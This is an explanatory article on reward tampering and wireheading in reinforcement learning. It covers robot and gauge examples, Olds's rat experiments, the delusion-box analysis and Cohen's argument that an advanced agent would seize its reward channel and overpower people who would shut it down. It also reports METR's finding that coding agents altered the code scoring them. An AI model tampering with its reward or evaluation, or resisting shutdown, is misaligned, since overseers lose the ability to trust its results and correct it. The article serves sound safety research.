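# Grounding an artificial agent's internal reward so that it cannot be trivially maximised

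## What an internal reward is and where its link to a goal can break

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns from a numerical score called the reward. The designer writes a rule that turns events into rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour until the rewards are high. In most textbook problems the reward is computed outside the agent, as in a board game. Some agents instead compute an internal reward from sensor readings, beliefs about the world or the state of their own bodies. Such an agent may find an easy way to raise the reward that does nothing for the designer's purpose. Grounding an internal reward means building the agent so that the reward stays tied to that purpose.

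### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step the environment is in some state, meaning a full description of how things stand. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. An agent rarely has access to the whole state. A robot, for example, must act on what its cameras and gauges measure.

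A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. Learning consists of changing the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task), with each reward losing weight the later it comes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

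The best policy is the one with the highest average return. A learning algorithm searches for this policy by trial and error, but in any task large enough to be interesting, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find it.

### Task reward and internal reward

Task reward represents what the designer wants done. For example, an agent might get a point for winning a game or for each room it cleans. Internal reward is computed by the agent's own machinery from its observations, beliefs or bodily variables. Much of the literature calls these "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" reward. The line between them is not sharp. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, argue from evolution that reward signals lie along a continuum.

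Why would a designer add internal reward at all, if the task reward already covers what matters? Mostly because task reward tends to be sparse. Take DoorKey, a small grid puzzle on which Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested an internal reward. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square within 640 steps. Reaching the goal pays between 0.1 and 1, more for a quick arrival, and nothing before that pays anything. An untrained agent moves more or less at random and may go a long time without one success, and a learner without successes has nothing to learn from. So designers pay the agent a little for exploring, or for steps along the way such as picking up the key. In the usual arrangement the learner receives a sum:

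reward = task reward + c × internal reward

where c is a weight that the designer sets.

Another reason to give an agent an internal reward is autonomy. A robot working alone in a building at night has nobody to score it, and its task reward doesn't reflect needs such as charge until the robot has already stopped. In animals, hunger prompts eating long before starvation does any damage, and some designers copy this by rewarding the agent for relieving a need ("homeostatic reward"). Metoyer points out, though, that relieving a drive doesn't always serve the organism, and something that relieves the drive directly can bypass its purpose.

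### A robot and its battery gauge

Picture a cleaning robot whose designer wants it never to run flat in the middle of a job, and so gives it an internal reward for a high battery gauge. The reward depends on the charge through a chain:

charge in the cells → gauge → stored estimate → reward function → learner

The gauge, say a voltage meter, measures the energy in the cells. The robot's software stores the measurement as a number b, from 0 for flat to 1 for full. The reward function takes b and returns a reward, which in the simplest version is b itself. The learner uses the reward to adjust the policy. This chain is the learner's only connection to the cells. When b goes up, the learner strengthens whatever the robot was doing, by the same amount whether or not the charge also went up. A change at any link can therefore raise the reward even when the battery is empty.

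The link between reward and goal can break at the battery cells. To encourage trips to the charging dock, the designer might reward the robot each time charging begins, rather than for its level of charge. The robot can then earn rewards by repeatedly rolling on and off the dock. Each contact is real, the gauge is accurate and the software is unchanged. But if this movement uses as much charge as the contacts supply, the battery stays nearly empty while the rewards accumulate. This is called farming, which means repeating a rewarded event in the world only for its reward, while leaving the reward process intact. In Metoyer's account, the farming agent drops a key and picks it up again because each pick-up is rewarded.

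A robot with an arm could break the link at the gauge by clipping the meter's leads to another, fully charged battery. The meter would read full, b would go to 1 and the robot would get the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The extreme case is the "delusion box", an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite all its own observations. The robot could also leave the meter alone and write a 1 into the memory location that holds b. These are all examples of reward-input tampering, in which the reward function still runs as written but receives false information.

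At the next link, the robot edits the reward function so that it returns 1 whatever the value of b. This is reward-function tampering, a change to the rule that turns information into reward. Everitt and colleagues also use the term for interference with the program's output on its way to the learner, and for interference with the people or data that update the rule. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always returns the maximum.

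The standard textbook account excludes most of this by convention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* always treats the reward computation as external to the agent, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. That is reasonable for a chess program, whose moves cannot affect the code that decides who won. But a robot's reward function is a file on an onboard computer and the gauge is a part with two wires, and both belong to the physical world the robot acts on, as does the dirt on the floor. Someone therefore has to engineer the separation that the convention assumes.

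### Tampering or a bad specification?

The robot could also drive to the dock, charge fully and stay there for good. The gauge would correctly show a full battery, and the robot would have interfered with nothing, but the floors would stay filthy because the designer asked for the wrong thing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes a badly specified reward function, which measures what its author built it to measure but captures the goal poorly, from tampering, in which the agent interferes with how the reward is computed or observed.

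The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. A better specification that rewards clean rooms as well as charge gets the robot off the dock, but it doesn't help if the robot can write to its own memory, since it can overwrite the new reward as easily as the old one. Locking the memory prevents this, but a robot rewarded only for charge will still stay on the dock. Farming is closer to bad specification than to tampering, because the reward mechanism works but its rule rewards the same event repeatedly.

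Some behaviour is hard to classify as tampering or not. A battery's voltage sags under load and recovers at rest, so a robot that cuts its motors will get a higher reading from the same nearly empty cells. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relation between the observation and the relevant facts beyond its intended range of variation. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this is within the intended range. Whether cutting the motors is also within range depends on which variations in the reading the designer meant to allow. Everitt and colleagues also define reward-function tampering partly by the designer's intentions, and they accept that a mathematical description of states, actions and rewards is therefore not enough to determine whether an agent is tampering. Someone must also specify which part of the world counts as the reward function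 and which conditions the designer was relying on.

The parked robot and the memory-writing robot have each found a trivial maximum, an easy behaviour that brings the highest possible reward, or nearly so, whether or not it serves the goal. When the gauge is the only source of reward, a robot that works and recharges as it should might average b = 0.6, because cleaning drains the battery. Its return at γ = 0.99 is then 60. A robot that fixes b at 1 from the first step gets 100, the highest possible return, and so does one that starts with a full battery and sits on the dock. Farming reaches such a maximum only if each round brings enough reward, and often it does not.

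Suppose the robot also receives a task reward for cleaning. Once it has fixed b at 1, it collects the full internal reward wherever it is, so it can go off to clean and earn the task reward as well. It still has a reason to recharge, because it can't clean with a flat battery. The robot's best policy may well be to tamper once and then do its job. Showing that a robot will tamper is therefore not enough to show that it will abandon its task, or vice versa.

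### The rats

The older name for reward tampering is "wireheading", which refers to a real wire in the brain. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, set out to study the part of the brain that controls sleep, using an electrode to pass small currents into it. In one rat the electrode missed its target. Olds recalled that this rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it got the current (reprinted in Thompson 1999, *James Olds*).

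*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) describes experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press sent a pulse into the brain, and for another half hour the lever did nothing. Olds reported that the first rat given the lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When the current was turned off, the rat pressed about seven more times and fell asleep. In another test, Olds kept a rat from food for a day, then put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms and the stimulation halfway along one of them. The rat stopped at the halfway point every time and never went on to the food.

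The familiar story of rats pressing a lever until they starve combines several later experiments. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded a rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. But the results depended heavily on the electrode's position. With the electrode in the septal area, the region named in the title of the 1954 paper, a rat that pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for one hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times a day when it had the lever all the time. The starvation comes from an experiment in Olds's article *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, in which rats could eat for only 45 minutes a day. When they could choose the current instead, they gave up food almost entirely and would have died if the experimenter had not intervened.

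The current bypasses the food, the tongue and the stomach and arrives at the point that corresponds to the end of the robot's chain, where the signal reaches the learner. Everitt and colleagues therefore list the rats as a real case of reward-function tampering. The word "wireheading" came through science fiction. From 1969 on, Larry Niven wrote about "wireheads" who run current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. Some writers on AI use the word for any tampering with the reward channel, and others for only one kind.

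### Two questions about any design

Whether the best policy tampers depends on the reward and the environment, and can often be determined mathematically before anything is trained. Even if the best policy does tamper, a given agent may not, because it may be unable to or may never discover how. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That limitation now offers less protection. By 2025, the evaluation group METR had found language models, working as coding agents, altering the code that scored them.

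Even a small model will find a simple exploit. Africa and Ting trained language models on a reward that consisted only of the model's grade for its own answer. The best policy is then to give every answer full marks, regardless of its quality. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05.

A real learner may tamper even when the best policy does not, or may neglect the task for tampering when the best policy would still complete it. Analysing the best policy is therefore not enough to show that a design is safe. Metoyer gave an agent in the DoorKey puzzle a homeostatic reward with a fixed ceiling, plus an action that instantly reset its needs. On every sampled layout, the best behaviour Metoyer found by calculation used the action once or twice in an episode and still reached the goal. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning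 algorithm, learned to solve the puzzle in 2 of 80 training runs with the action available and in 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer gave these agents an easy means of tampering, much as Olds gave the rats a lever, so the result does not show whether they would have found one unaided.

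## Why a reward maximiser takes control of its own input

The agents in the DoorKey puzzle were simple learners, and most of them failed a puzzle that the best policy would have solved. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered an agent with unlimited power to predict and plan. They argued that even this agent would tamper with its reward process as soon as it was sure enough that it could.

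### An agent with a delusion box

The agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it shows what a perfect reward maximiser would do.

Ring and Orseau put a device between the environment and the agent's inputs. The ordinary world, which they call the inner environment, produces an observation oᵉ. The delusion box turns it into the observation o that the agent receives:

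o = d(oᵉ)

The agent writes the program d, so every action consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action in the inner environment. At first d passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any means by which an agent could alter its own inputs, such as the charged battery that the cleaning robot clips to its meter.

### When the reward seeker uses the box

The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation, so the agent can write a program that replaces it with 1. The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward per step it expects to earn if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

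- If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step when the box exists and at worst 0 when it doesn't. Trying is therefore worth at least p.
- If the agent doesn't try, it gets r when the box exists and at best 1 when it doesn't. Not trying is therefore worth at most pr + (1 − p).

The agent is certain to prefer the box once the first amount exceeds the second:

p > pr + 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r)

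For r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that earns 0.9 per step has less to gain, so its threshold is higher, at about 0.91. The threshold is below 1 whenever r is below 1, so even an agent that does well honestly will use the box once it is confident enough in it.

The calculation is deliberately unfavourable to tampering because it assumes that, in a world without a box, honest work earns the maximum reward and a failed attempt earns nothing. The agent will therefore have started using the box by the time it reaches the threshold, and may start much sooner. If instead honest work earns r whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt reduces reward by a small amount c per step, the agent tries the box when p > c/(1 − r + c). With r = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a probability of 0.17 is enough. If a failed attempt doesn't reduce reward at all, any probability above zero is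 enough.

Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough to raise p as high as the argument requires. A real learner may never try the action that would reveal the box.

The reward seeker has to falsify only its reward, so it can leave the rest of its observation accurate. In the earlier example, a robot that had fixed its battery reading still had a reason to clean, because it also received a task reward that it couldn't forge. The delusion box removes that reason because it covers every input, including the task reward. The agent's only remaining reason to act is to stay in operation. When Ring and Orseau let the environment alter the agent's code, the reward seeker behaves like an agent whose only aim is survival.

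### Agents with other aims

Ring and Orseau test whether a different aim would help by keeping the same ideal planner and changing only what it values and how it weights the future.

The goal-seeking agent gets a value of 1 once, when it reaches a set goal, and each step of delay halves that value. It judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations alone. Suppose the goal is to have a parcel on a desk, fetching it takes ten steps, and three faked camera images would satisfy the test. Fetching the parcel is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, and using the box is worth at least p × 2⁻³, so the agent is sure to use the box once p exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. Replacing a numerical reward with a definite goal has made tampering easier, because faking success is quicker than achieving it. Bill Hibbard's remedy is meant to address this dependence on observations by defining the goal over the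 agent's model of the world.

The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so the number of mistakes it needs to learn a fact depends on how improbable that fact seemed at the outset. If worlds containing a delusion box have a combined starting probability of one in a thousand, about ten mistakes are enough to learn that it is in one of them. If the exact world it lives in has a starting probability of one in a trillion, identifying that world takes about forty. The agent therefore discovers the box long before it understands the world, and programs the box to output something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. Both this agent and the goal seeker blind themselves because they have to overwrite what they see, which the reward seeker doesn't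 have to do.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, so it seeks observations it could not have predicted. It can't learn anything new about the inner environment from an observation it wrote itself. Once it knows that the box exists, it can only learn more from outside the box, and constant use of the box would prevent that. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also conclude only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*, so it may still experiment with it occasionally.

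They suggest that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. That solves the tampering problem by giving up the designer's goal. A knowledge-seeking robot would have no reason to clean a floor unless it learned something from doing so.

### What does the reward stand for?

Ring and Orseau's reward seeker values the reward signal by definition. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent has no way to establish that its reward means something in the world is good. So even if the designer intends the reward to mean this, a sufficiently intelligent agent would not necessarily pursue the good thing.

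In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in which a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Because the displayed number is always correct, the thought experiment rules out a badly specified reward.

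The agent has to learn how its actions lead to reward, and at least two models fit everything it has seen:

- The far model (Cohen calls it "distal") predicts that the reward equals the number on the box.
- The near model ("proximal") predicts that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the camera and the box, the two numbers are the same, so no amount of past data can show which model is right. The agent can find out by holding up a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the far model, the one the designer hoped the agent would adopt.

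Observations can help the agent choose between the models, but they can only favour the near one. The agent receives whatever reward signal arrives, regardless of what the designer meant it to represent, so any test in which the signal differs from its intended meaning will always support the model based on the signal. The designer could try to correct this in training by holding up the paper and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen answers that the near model then needs only one extra condition, that reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Each such correction makes the near model more complicated, and Cohen leaves open whether enough of them could make an agent disregard it.

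### The assumptions

Cohen and colleagues limit their argument to an advanced agent that learns its goal and plans its actions in an environment it doesn't fully know. The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen examines one by one in the interview and in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that gets fifty tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games and must quickly work out what scores points in each one. An agent built for a single narrow task may not need this ability.
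2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, and so looks for information when it is worth the cost. Cohen has designed a theoretical agent that breaks this assumption. It keeps many models that fit its experience and judges each plan by whichever plausible model predicts the worst result, which makes untried schemes look bad.
3. The agent doesn't begin with a strong bias against the near model. This fails for a program that has only ever played chess, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a model with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. A robot that already has to understand cameras and computers can represent the near model at little extra cost.
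4. A test between the models is possible and cheap. It may be too expensive for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards. It is impossible for an agent that has stopped seeing rewards and knows it. Cohen expects such an agent to serve both models at once, by putting a 1 in front of the camera and also trying to raise the number on the box.
5. If the agent has many kinds of action available, some way to secure control of the signal probably exists, unless theory rules it out. Cohen has proposed a design meant to rule it out, in which the agent and the person who rewards it are sealed in a room, and the agent cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens.
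6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win. The contest here is with the people who would switch the agent off.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that tests its reward channel and then values the signal. The last two are needed for Cohen's larger conclusion, that the agent would take over the world. Cohen argues that an agent caught holding a piece of paper in front of its camera would soon be shut down, so a long-term planner would first make sure that nobody could interfere. Tampering on a smaller scale requires none of this. If nobody is watching the cleaning robot's meter, the robot can clip on another battery without overpowering anyone.

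Shortening the agent's horizon, which Cohen recommends as a way to break the fourth assumption, also protects more against large schemes than against small ones. Suppose the robot that averages a reward of 0.6 by working honestly can rig the meter, which takes k steps without reward and then brings a reward of 1 forever. Rigging has the higher return when γᵏ > 0.6, so the robot gains by any method that takes up to 50 steps at γ = 0.99, or up to four at γ = 0.9. With either discount factor, it would do worse by spending thousands of steps on seizing power than by working honestly, but four steps may be enough to move two wires.

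The argument does not apply to an agent that breaks any of its six assumptions. Cohen's essay estimates a 10% chance that, if developers built dangerously capable agents without trying to avoid these assumptions, every agent would happen to break at least one. Cohen describes the essay's estimates as deliberately optimistic. They are personal judgements, and the third assumption has the weakest support because nobody knows in general which models of reward will be simple for a trained system.

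### Does training by reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that an agent that learned from reward does not necessarily pursue reward. The hosts of Hear This Idea put this objection to Cohen using Turner's phrase "reward is not the optimisation target".

Turner's case concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the learner adjusts the policy after an episode by the rule

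change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, α is a step size, G is the return that followed the action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s. The last factor is the direction in which to change θ so that the action becomes more likely. The return appears only as a multiplier in this update. The policy itself need not take the reward as an input or contain any prediction of it. In the interview the hosts compare this to a breeder who picks the best performer from each litter of dogs. The dogs get better at the task from one generation to the next, and none of them has to know that there is a competition.

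Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, probably recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. Later the robot learns that the button changes its behaviour. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button then, because its decisions still come from habits and aims to do with rubbish. A robot with such aims would even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of binning rubbish.

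Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce a reward seeker, because it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If binning rubbish is the only way to get reward during training, an agent that cares about rubbish scores as well as one that cares about reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their main aim, and many use contraception. Mathematical guarantees that a learner will reach the best policy don't show that training must produce reward seekers either, because they typically require the learner to try every action many times, and a robot that did that in the real world would soon destroy itself.

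None of this undermines Ring and Orseau's derivation. Turner accepts that AIXI would tamper, and denies only that AIXI is a good guide to the systems that real training produces. His disagreement with Cohen is more direct.

### The replies

Cohen's main reply relies on the example of the series of unfamiliar video games. An agent that does well in them can't rely on fixed aims from earlier training, because it has to find out what counts as success in each new game. It must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. Cohen doesn't mind whether we call this wanting reward or wanting success, because either way the agent is guided by an observation it can interfere with.

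This argument seems right for agents that keep learning their goals while they work. It applies much less to a policy that stops learning after training and no longer sees any reward. Cohen answers that such agents will be of limited use, which is a prediction about what developers will want to build.

Cohen also disputes the analogies. Evolution is slow, and it can test a trait only by waiting to see how many offspring people actually have. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world could instead train a policy on imagined situations, including ones in which the usual signs of success don't match the reward. Most humans don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuits, but Cohen argues that this is poor evidence about what an agent trained purely by reward would want, because many human desires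 are innate. For example, people feel attracted to others before any experience has rewarded the feeling.

Turner and Cohen disagree partly about words. Turner would describe a chess program as wanting to win, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning and is enormously biased against any other explanation. They also disagree about how common that bias is. Turner expects training to produce something like it routinely, because an agent learns to deal with rubbish and bins long before it learns about its reward. Cohen expects the bias to disappear in agents that must understand the wider world and keep an open mind about what they are supposed to do.

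Language models have weakened Turner's argument because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A thought such as "this will get a high reward" can therefore occur early and be strengthened. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original argument had overlooked this, and now considers reward seeking more likely. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously, and regards most of the cheating seen in language models as gaming the task's specification.

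For a designer who wants to prevent tampering, the agent's motives may matter less than this debate suggests. If the agent happens to press the button during training, the same update that strengthens binning rubbish will strengthen pressing the button. Turner accepts this, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. Metoyer's DoorKey agents, which learned by one of the methods that Turner's argument covers, had their reset action from the start. One can explain why most of them failed the puzzle without supposing that they wanted reward.

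### Which robots do the arguments cover?

Suppose one version of the cleaning robot has a program that simulates possible futures, predicts the reward signal in each and carries out the plan with the highest total. Ring and Orseau's argument applies directly to this version, to the extent that its predictions are good enough to include the meter and the wires. It pursues reward because its program ranks plans by reward, regardless of what its training reinforced.

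Cohen's argument is about another version of the robot, which has no fixed idea of its job and works out what its owners want from their daily ratings. The risk rises the further ahead the robot plans and the more it understands about how the ratings reach it. The risk falls if the robot can't easily run a test, for example because the ratings have stopped.

A third version learned to clean in a simulator through a policy-gradient method, and the company froze its policy before delivery. Turner's objection is strongest here. If the simulator contained no meter that the robot could rig, training never rewarded rigging one, and the finished robot has no reward to pursue. If the simulator did contain one, the robot may have learned to rig it and would keep doing so after delivery.

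## Curiosity rewards, their trivial maxima and how to tie them to a task

Among Ring and Orseau's agents, only the knowledge seeker had a reason not to use the delusion box. Designers of practical systems have a similar aim when they use internal rewards to make an agent explore. These rewards don't depend on a task, so the same formula works in a maze, a video game or a kitchen. But each has a trivial maximum, which the agent can usually reach without tampering.

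### Prediction error and the noisy television

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for being wrong. The agent contains a world model, a component that predicts what will come next, and the reward is the size of the model's error:

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖

Here s is the current state, a is the action, f(s, a) is the model's prediction of the next state, and s′ is the actual next state. The reward is high where the model predicts poorly. As the model learns, the reward falls and the agent explores elsewhere.

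Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments. The better of their two main versions outscored a random player in three-quarters of the 48 Atari games, although the agents never received the score. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, and losing brings back a starting wall the agent already knows well. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to place new sights along the way to success. If so, the link between curiosity and score came from the games, not the reward. When curious agents controlled both paddles in a version of Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game emulator malfunctioned.

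The weakness appears when the next observation is random. Even a perfect model then makes errors, and its average error depends only on how random the observation is. Researchers had long illustrated this with an imagined television showing static. Burda and colleagues tested the idea in a maze of nine rooms with a task reward only at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The team then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The curious agents then learned far more slowly, though some still learned to reach the goal in long enough runs.

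*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) reduces the problem to a 30 by 30 grid. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 binary pixels, which is fixed in one half of the grid and randomly redrawn at every visit in the other. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the error in a random cell can't fall below √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. Suppose a designer rewards prediction error with a weight of only 0.01 and adds a single task reward of 1 for reaching a goal. With γ = 0.99, staying in the random half forever has a return of 0.01 × 7.07 × 100, or about 7, so the best policy ignores the goal. In the experiment, which had no task reward, the agent rewarded for prediction error abandoned the learnable half within a few thousand steps.

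An early remedy was to measure the prediction error only in features that the agent can influence. A network learns to guess the agent's action from the observations before and after it, and the reward uses the features this network learns, called inverse dynamics features. These leave out a television that plays by itself, because its picture is unrelated to the agent's action. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that the method fails when the agent has a remote control, because the picture then reveals the action. That problem led to random network distillation (RND), in which the agent predicts the output of a fixed, randomly chosen network applied to the present observation, rather than predicting the future. The error falls for familiar observations but stays high for static, which never becomes familiar.

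### Surprise minimisation and the dark room

Some theories reverse the sign and reward the agent for observing what it expects:

r = log p(o)

where p(o) is the probability that the agent's model gave to the observation o. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to keep their long-run surprise, −log p(o), low. An agent with this reward has no use for a noisy television. Its trivial maximum seems to be a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected ever happens.

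Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that what surprises an agent depends on what kind of creature it is. An animal has built-in bodily expectations about its own temperature, its food and the variety of its surroundings. If it stays in a dark room, it will grow hungry, which is a surprising state for that animal. Only a creature adapted to dark rooms would find one unsurprising and stay.

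Suppose the cleaning robot's model gives a probability of 0.99 to a battery reading above half and 0.01 to a reading below. A robot parked in a cupboard gets a reward of log 0.99, or about −0.01, at each step until the battery falls below half, and log 0.01, or about −4.6, at each step after that. With γ = 0.99, a permanently low battery has a return of about −460, so the robot has a strong reason to leave the cupboard and charge.

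The reply answers the objection, but it makes the expectations do the reward function's job. For any reward R(o) over a finite set of observations, a designer can choose p(o) proportional to exp(R(o)). log p(o) then equals R(o) minus a constant, so an agent that minimises surprise does whatever a maximiser of R would do. Evolution supplied an animal's expectations, but someone has to write the robot's, and can write them as badly as any reward. If the robot instead learns its expectations from experience, it will come to expect a flat battery after long enough in the cupboard. If the expectations are about meter readings, the robot can also meet them by clipping a second battery to the meter. Rewarding a language model for confidence in its own answers is closely related to rewarding an agent for low surprise.

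### Learning progress

Also in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead of error:

r = (error before the update) − (error after the update)

Static is impossible to learn, so in theory an agent rewarded for its own improvement should get no reward from it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which concerns agents built on language models, lists this kind of reward among the four defining features of curiosity.

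The simplest version measures both errors on the observation that the model has just learned from. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, it did far better than prediction error but worse than moving at random. They attribute this to the noise in a single measurement. Another possible cause, based on a hand calculation, is that the agent is rewarded for fitting noise. Suppose each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the pattern just seen. In a random cell, the error on that pattern drops from 7.07 to 6.36, so the agent receives a reward of 0.71, although the model has learned nothing because the next pattern will be unrelated. The agent can collect this reward at every visit.

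Bhaskara and Wang start from a more ambitious quantity, the model's total improvement on everything the agent has visited so far. Without discounting, the sum of these improvements over training simplifies. The error after one update is the error before the next, so the intermediate terms cancel, and each visit contributes the error at that visit minus the error at the end of training. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it:

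r = e(s, a) − φ(s, a)

Here e is the model's present error and φ is the critic's estimate of the error that will remain after training. In a random cell both approach 7.07 and the reward approaches zero. The critic's task is easier than the model's because the critic learns only how hard a cell is to predict, not what it shows. Its estimates for random cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 of the 35,000 training steps.

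The table gives the model's final error on the learnable half of the grid, averaged over five runs. Lower is better.

| Internal reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
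| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

Random movement is hard to beat here because the grid has no walls, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method in larger environments. Some of the critic's mistakes are also harder to correct than others. If its estimate for a random cell is too low, the reward there stays high, so the agent returns and the extra visits correct the estimate. But if its estimate for a learnable cell is too high, the agent has a reason to avoid that cell and may never collect the evidence needed to correct the estimate. The agent can also earn the reward for learning a cell a second time if the model forgets it, because the model's error there becomes large again.

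Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compute the reward by comparing the model's present error with an estimate of the average error its previous version would have made. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions that include Gaussian noise, this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. In one test, a simulated car could explore a valley or take an action that froze it in place and showed it random numbers. Without this action, the method covered 76.5% of the possible states, compared with 90.9% for agents using inverse dynamics features and 91.2% for agents rewarded for disagreement among several models. With the action available, coverage fell to 67.0%, 12.8% and 61.0% respectively. Measuring progress made the agent much less vulnerable to noise, but it explored more slowly when there was no noise to avoid.

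Solving the noise problem does not tie the reward to a task. A cleaning robot can make real learning progress by memorising the pattern of every carpet in the building without cleaning any of them. The reward also depends on what the agent is meant to learn about. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent rewarded for information about the present state of the world. Each throw of a fair die gives it log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information, so it can keep earning reward by throwing the die forever. An agent rewarded for learning the rules of the world would earn nothing more once it knew the die was fair. Static on a screen differs from the die because it may reveal nothing about any hidden state. According to *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026), Tinker, Doya and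 Tani found in 2024 that curiosity about hidden states withstood noisy observations better than prediction error did.

### Visit counts

A simpler way to encourage exploration is to reward the agent for going where it has rarely been:

r = α/n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s and α sets the size of the reward. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, used this reward in the DoorKey puzzle. They defined the state as the agent's position and whether it held the key, and restarted the count in every episode. The first visit to a state earned α, the second α/2 and the third α/3.

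Because the counts restart, the agent can collect the same rewards again in each episode by wandering. At α = 0.025, visiting forty states once each brings as much reward, before discounting, as reaching the goal. Agents trained with this bonus learned the puzzle, but took an average of 62 steps per episode once they had settled. A corrected bonus, which the shaping theorem below makes possible, reduced this to 51. Agents with no bonus failed to learn the puzzle in that setting, so removing the bonus would not have solved the problem.

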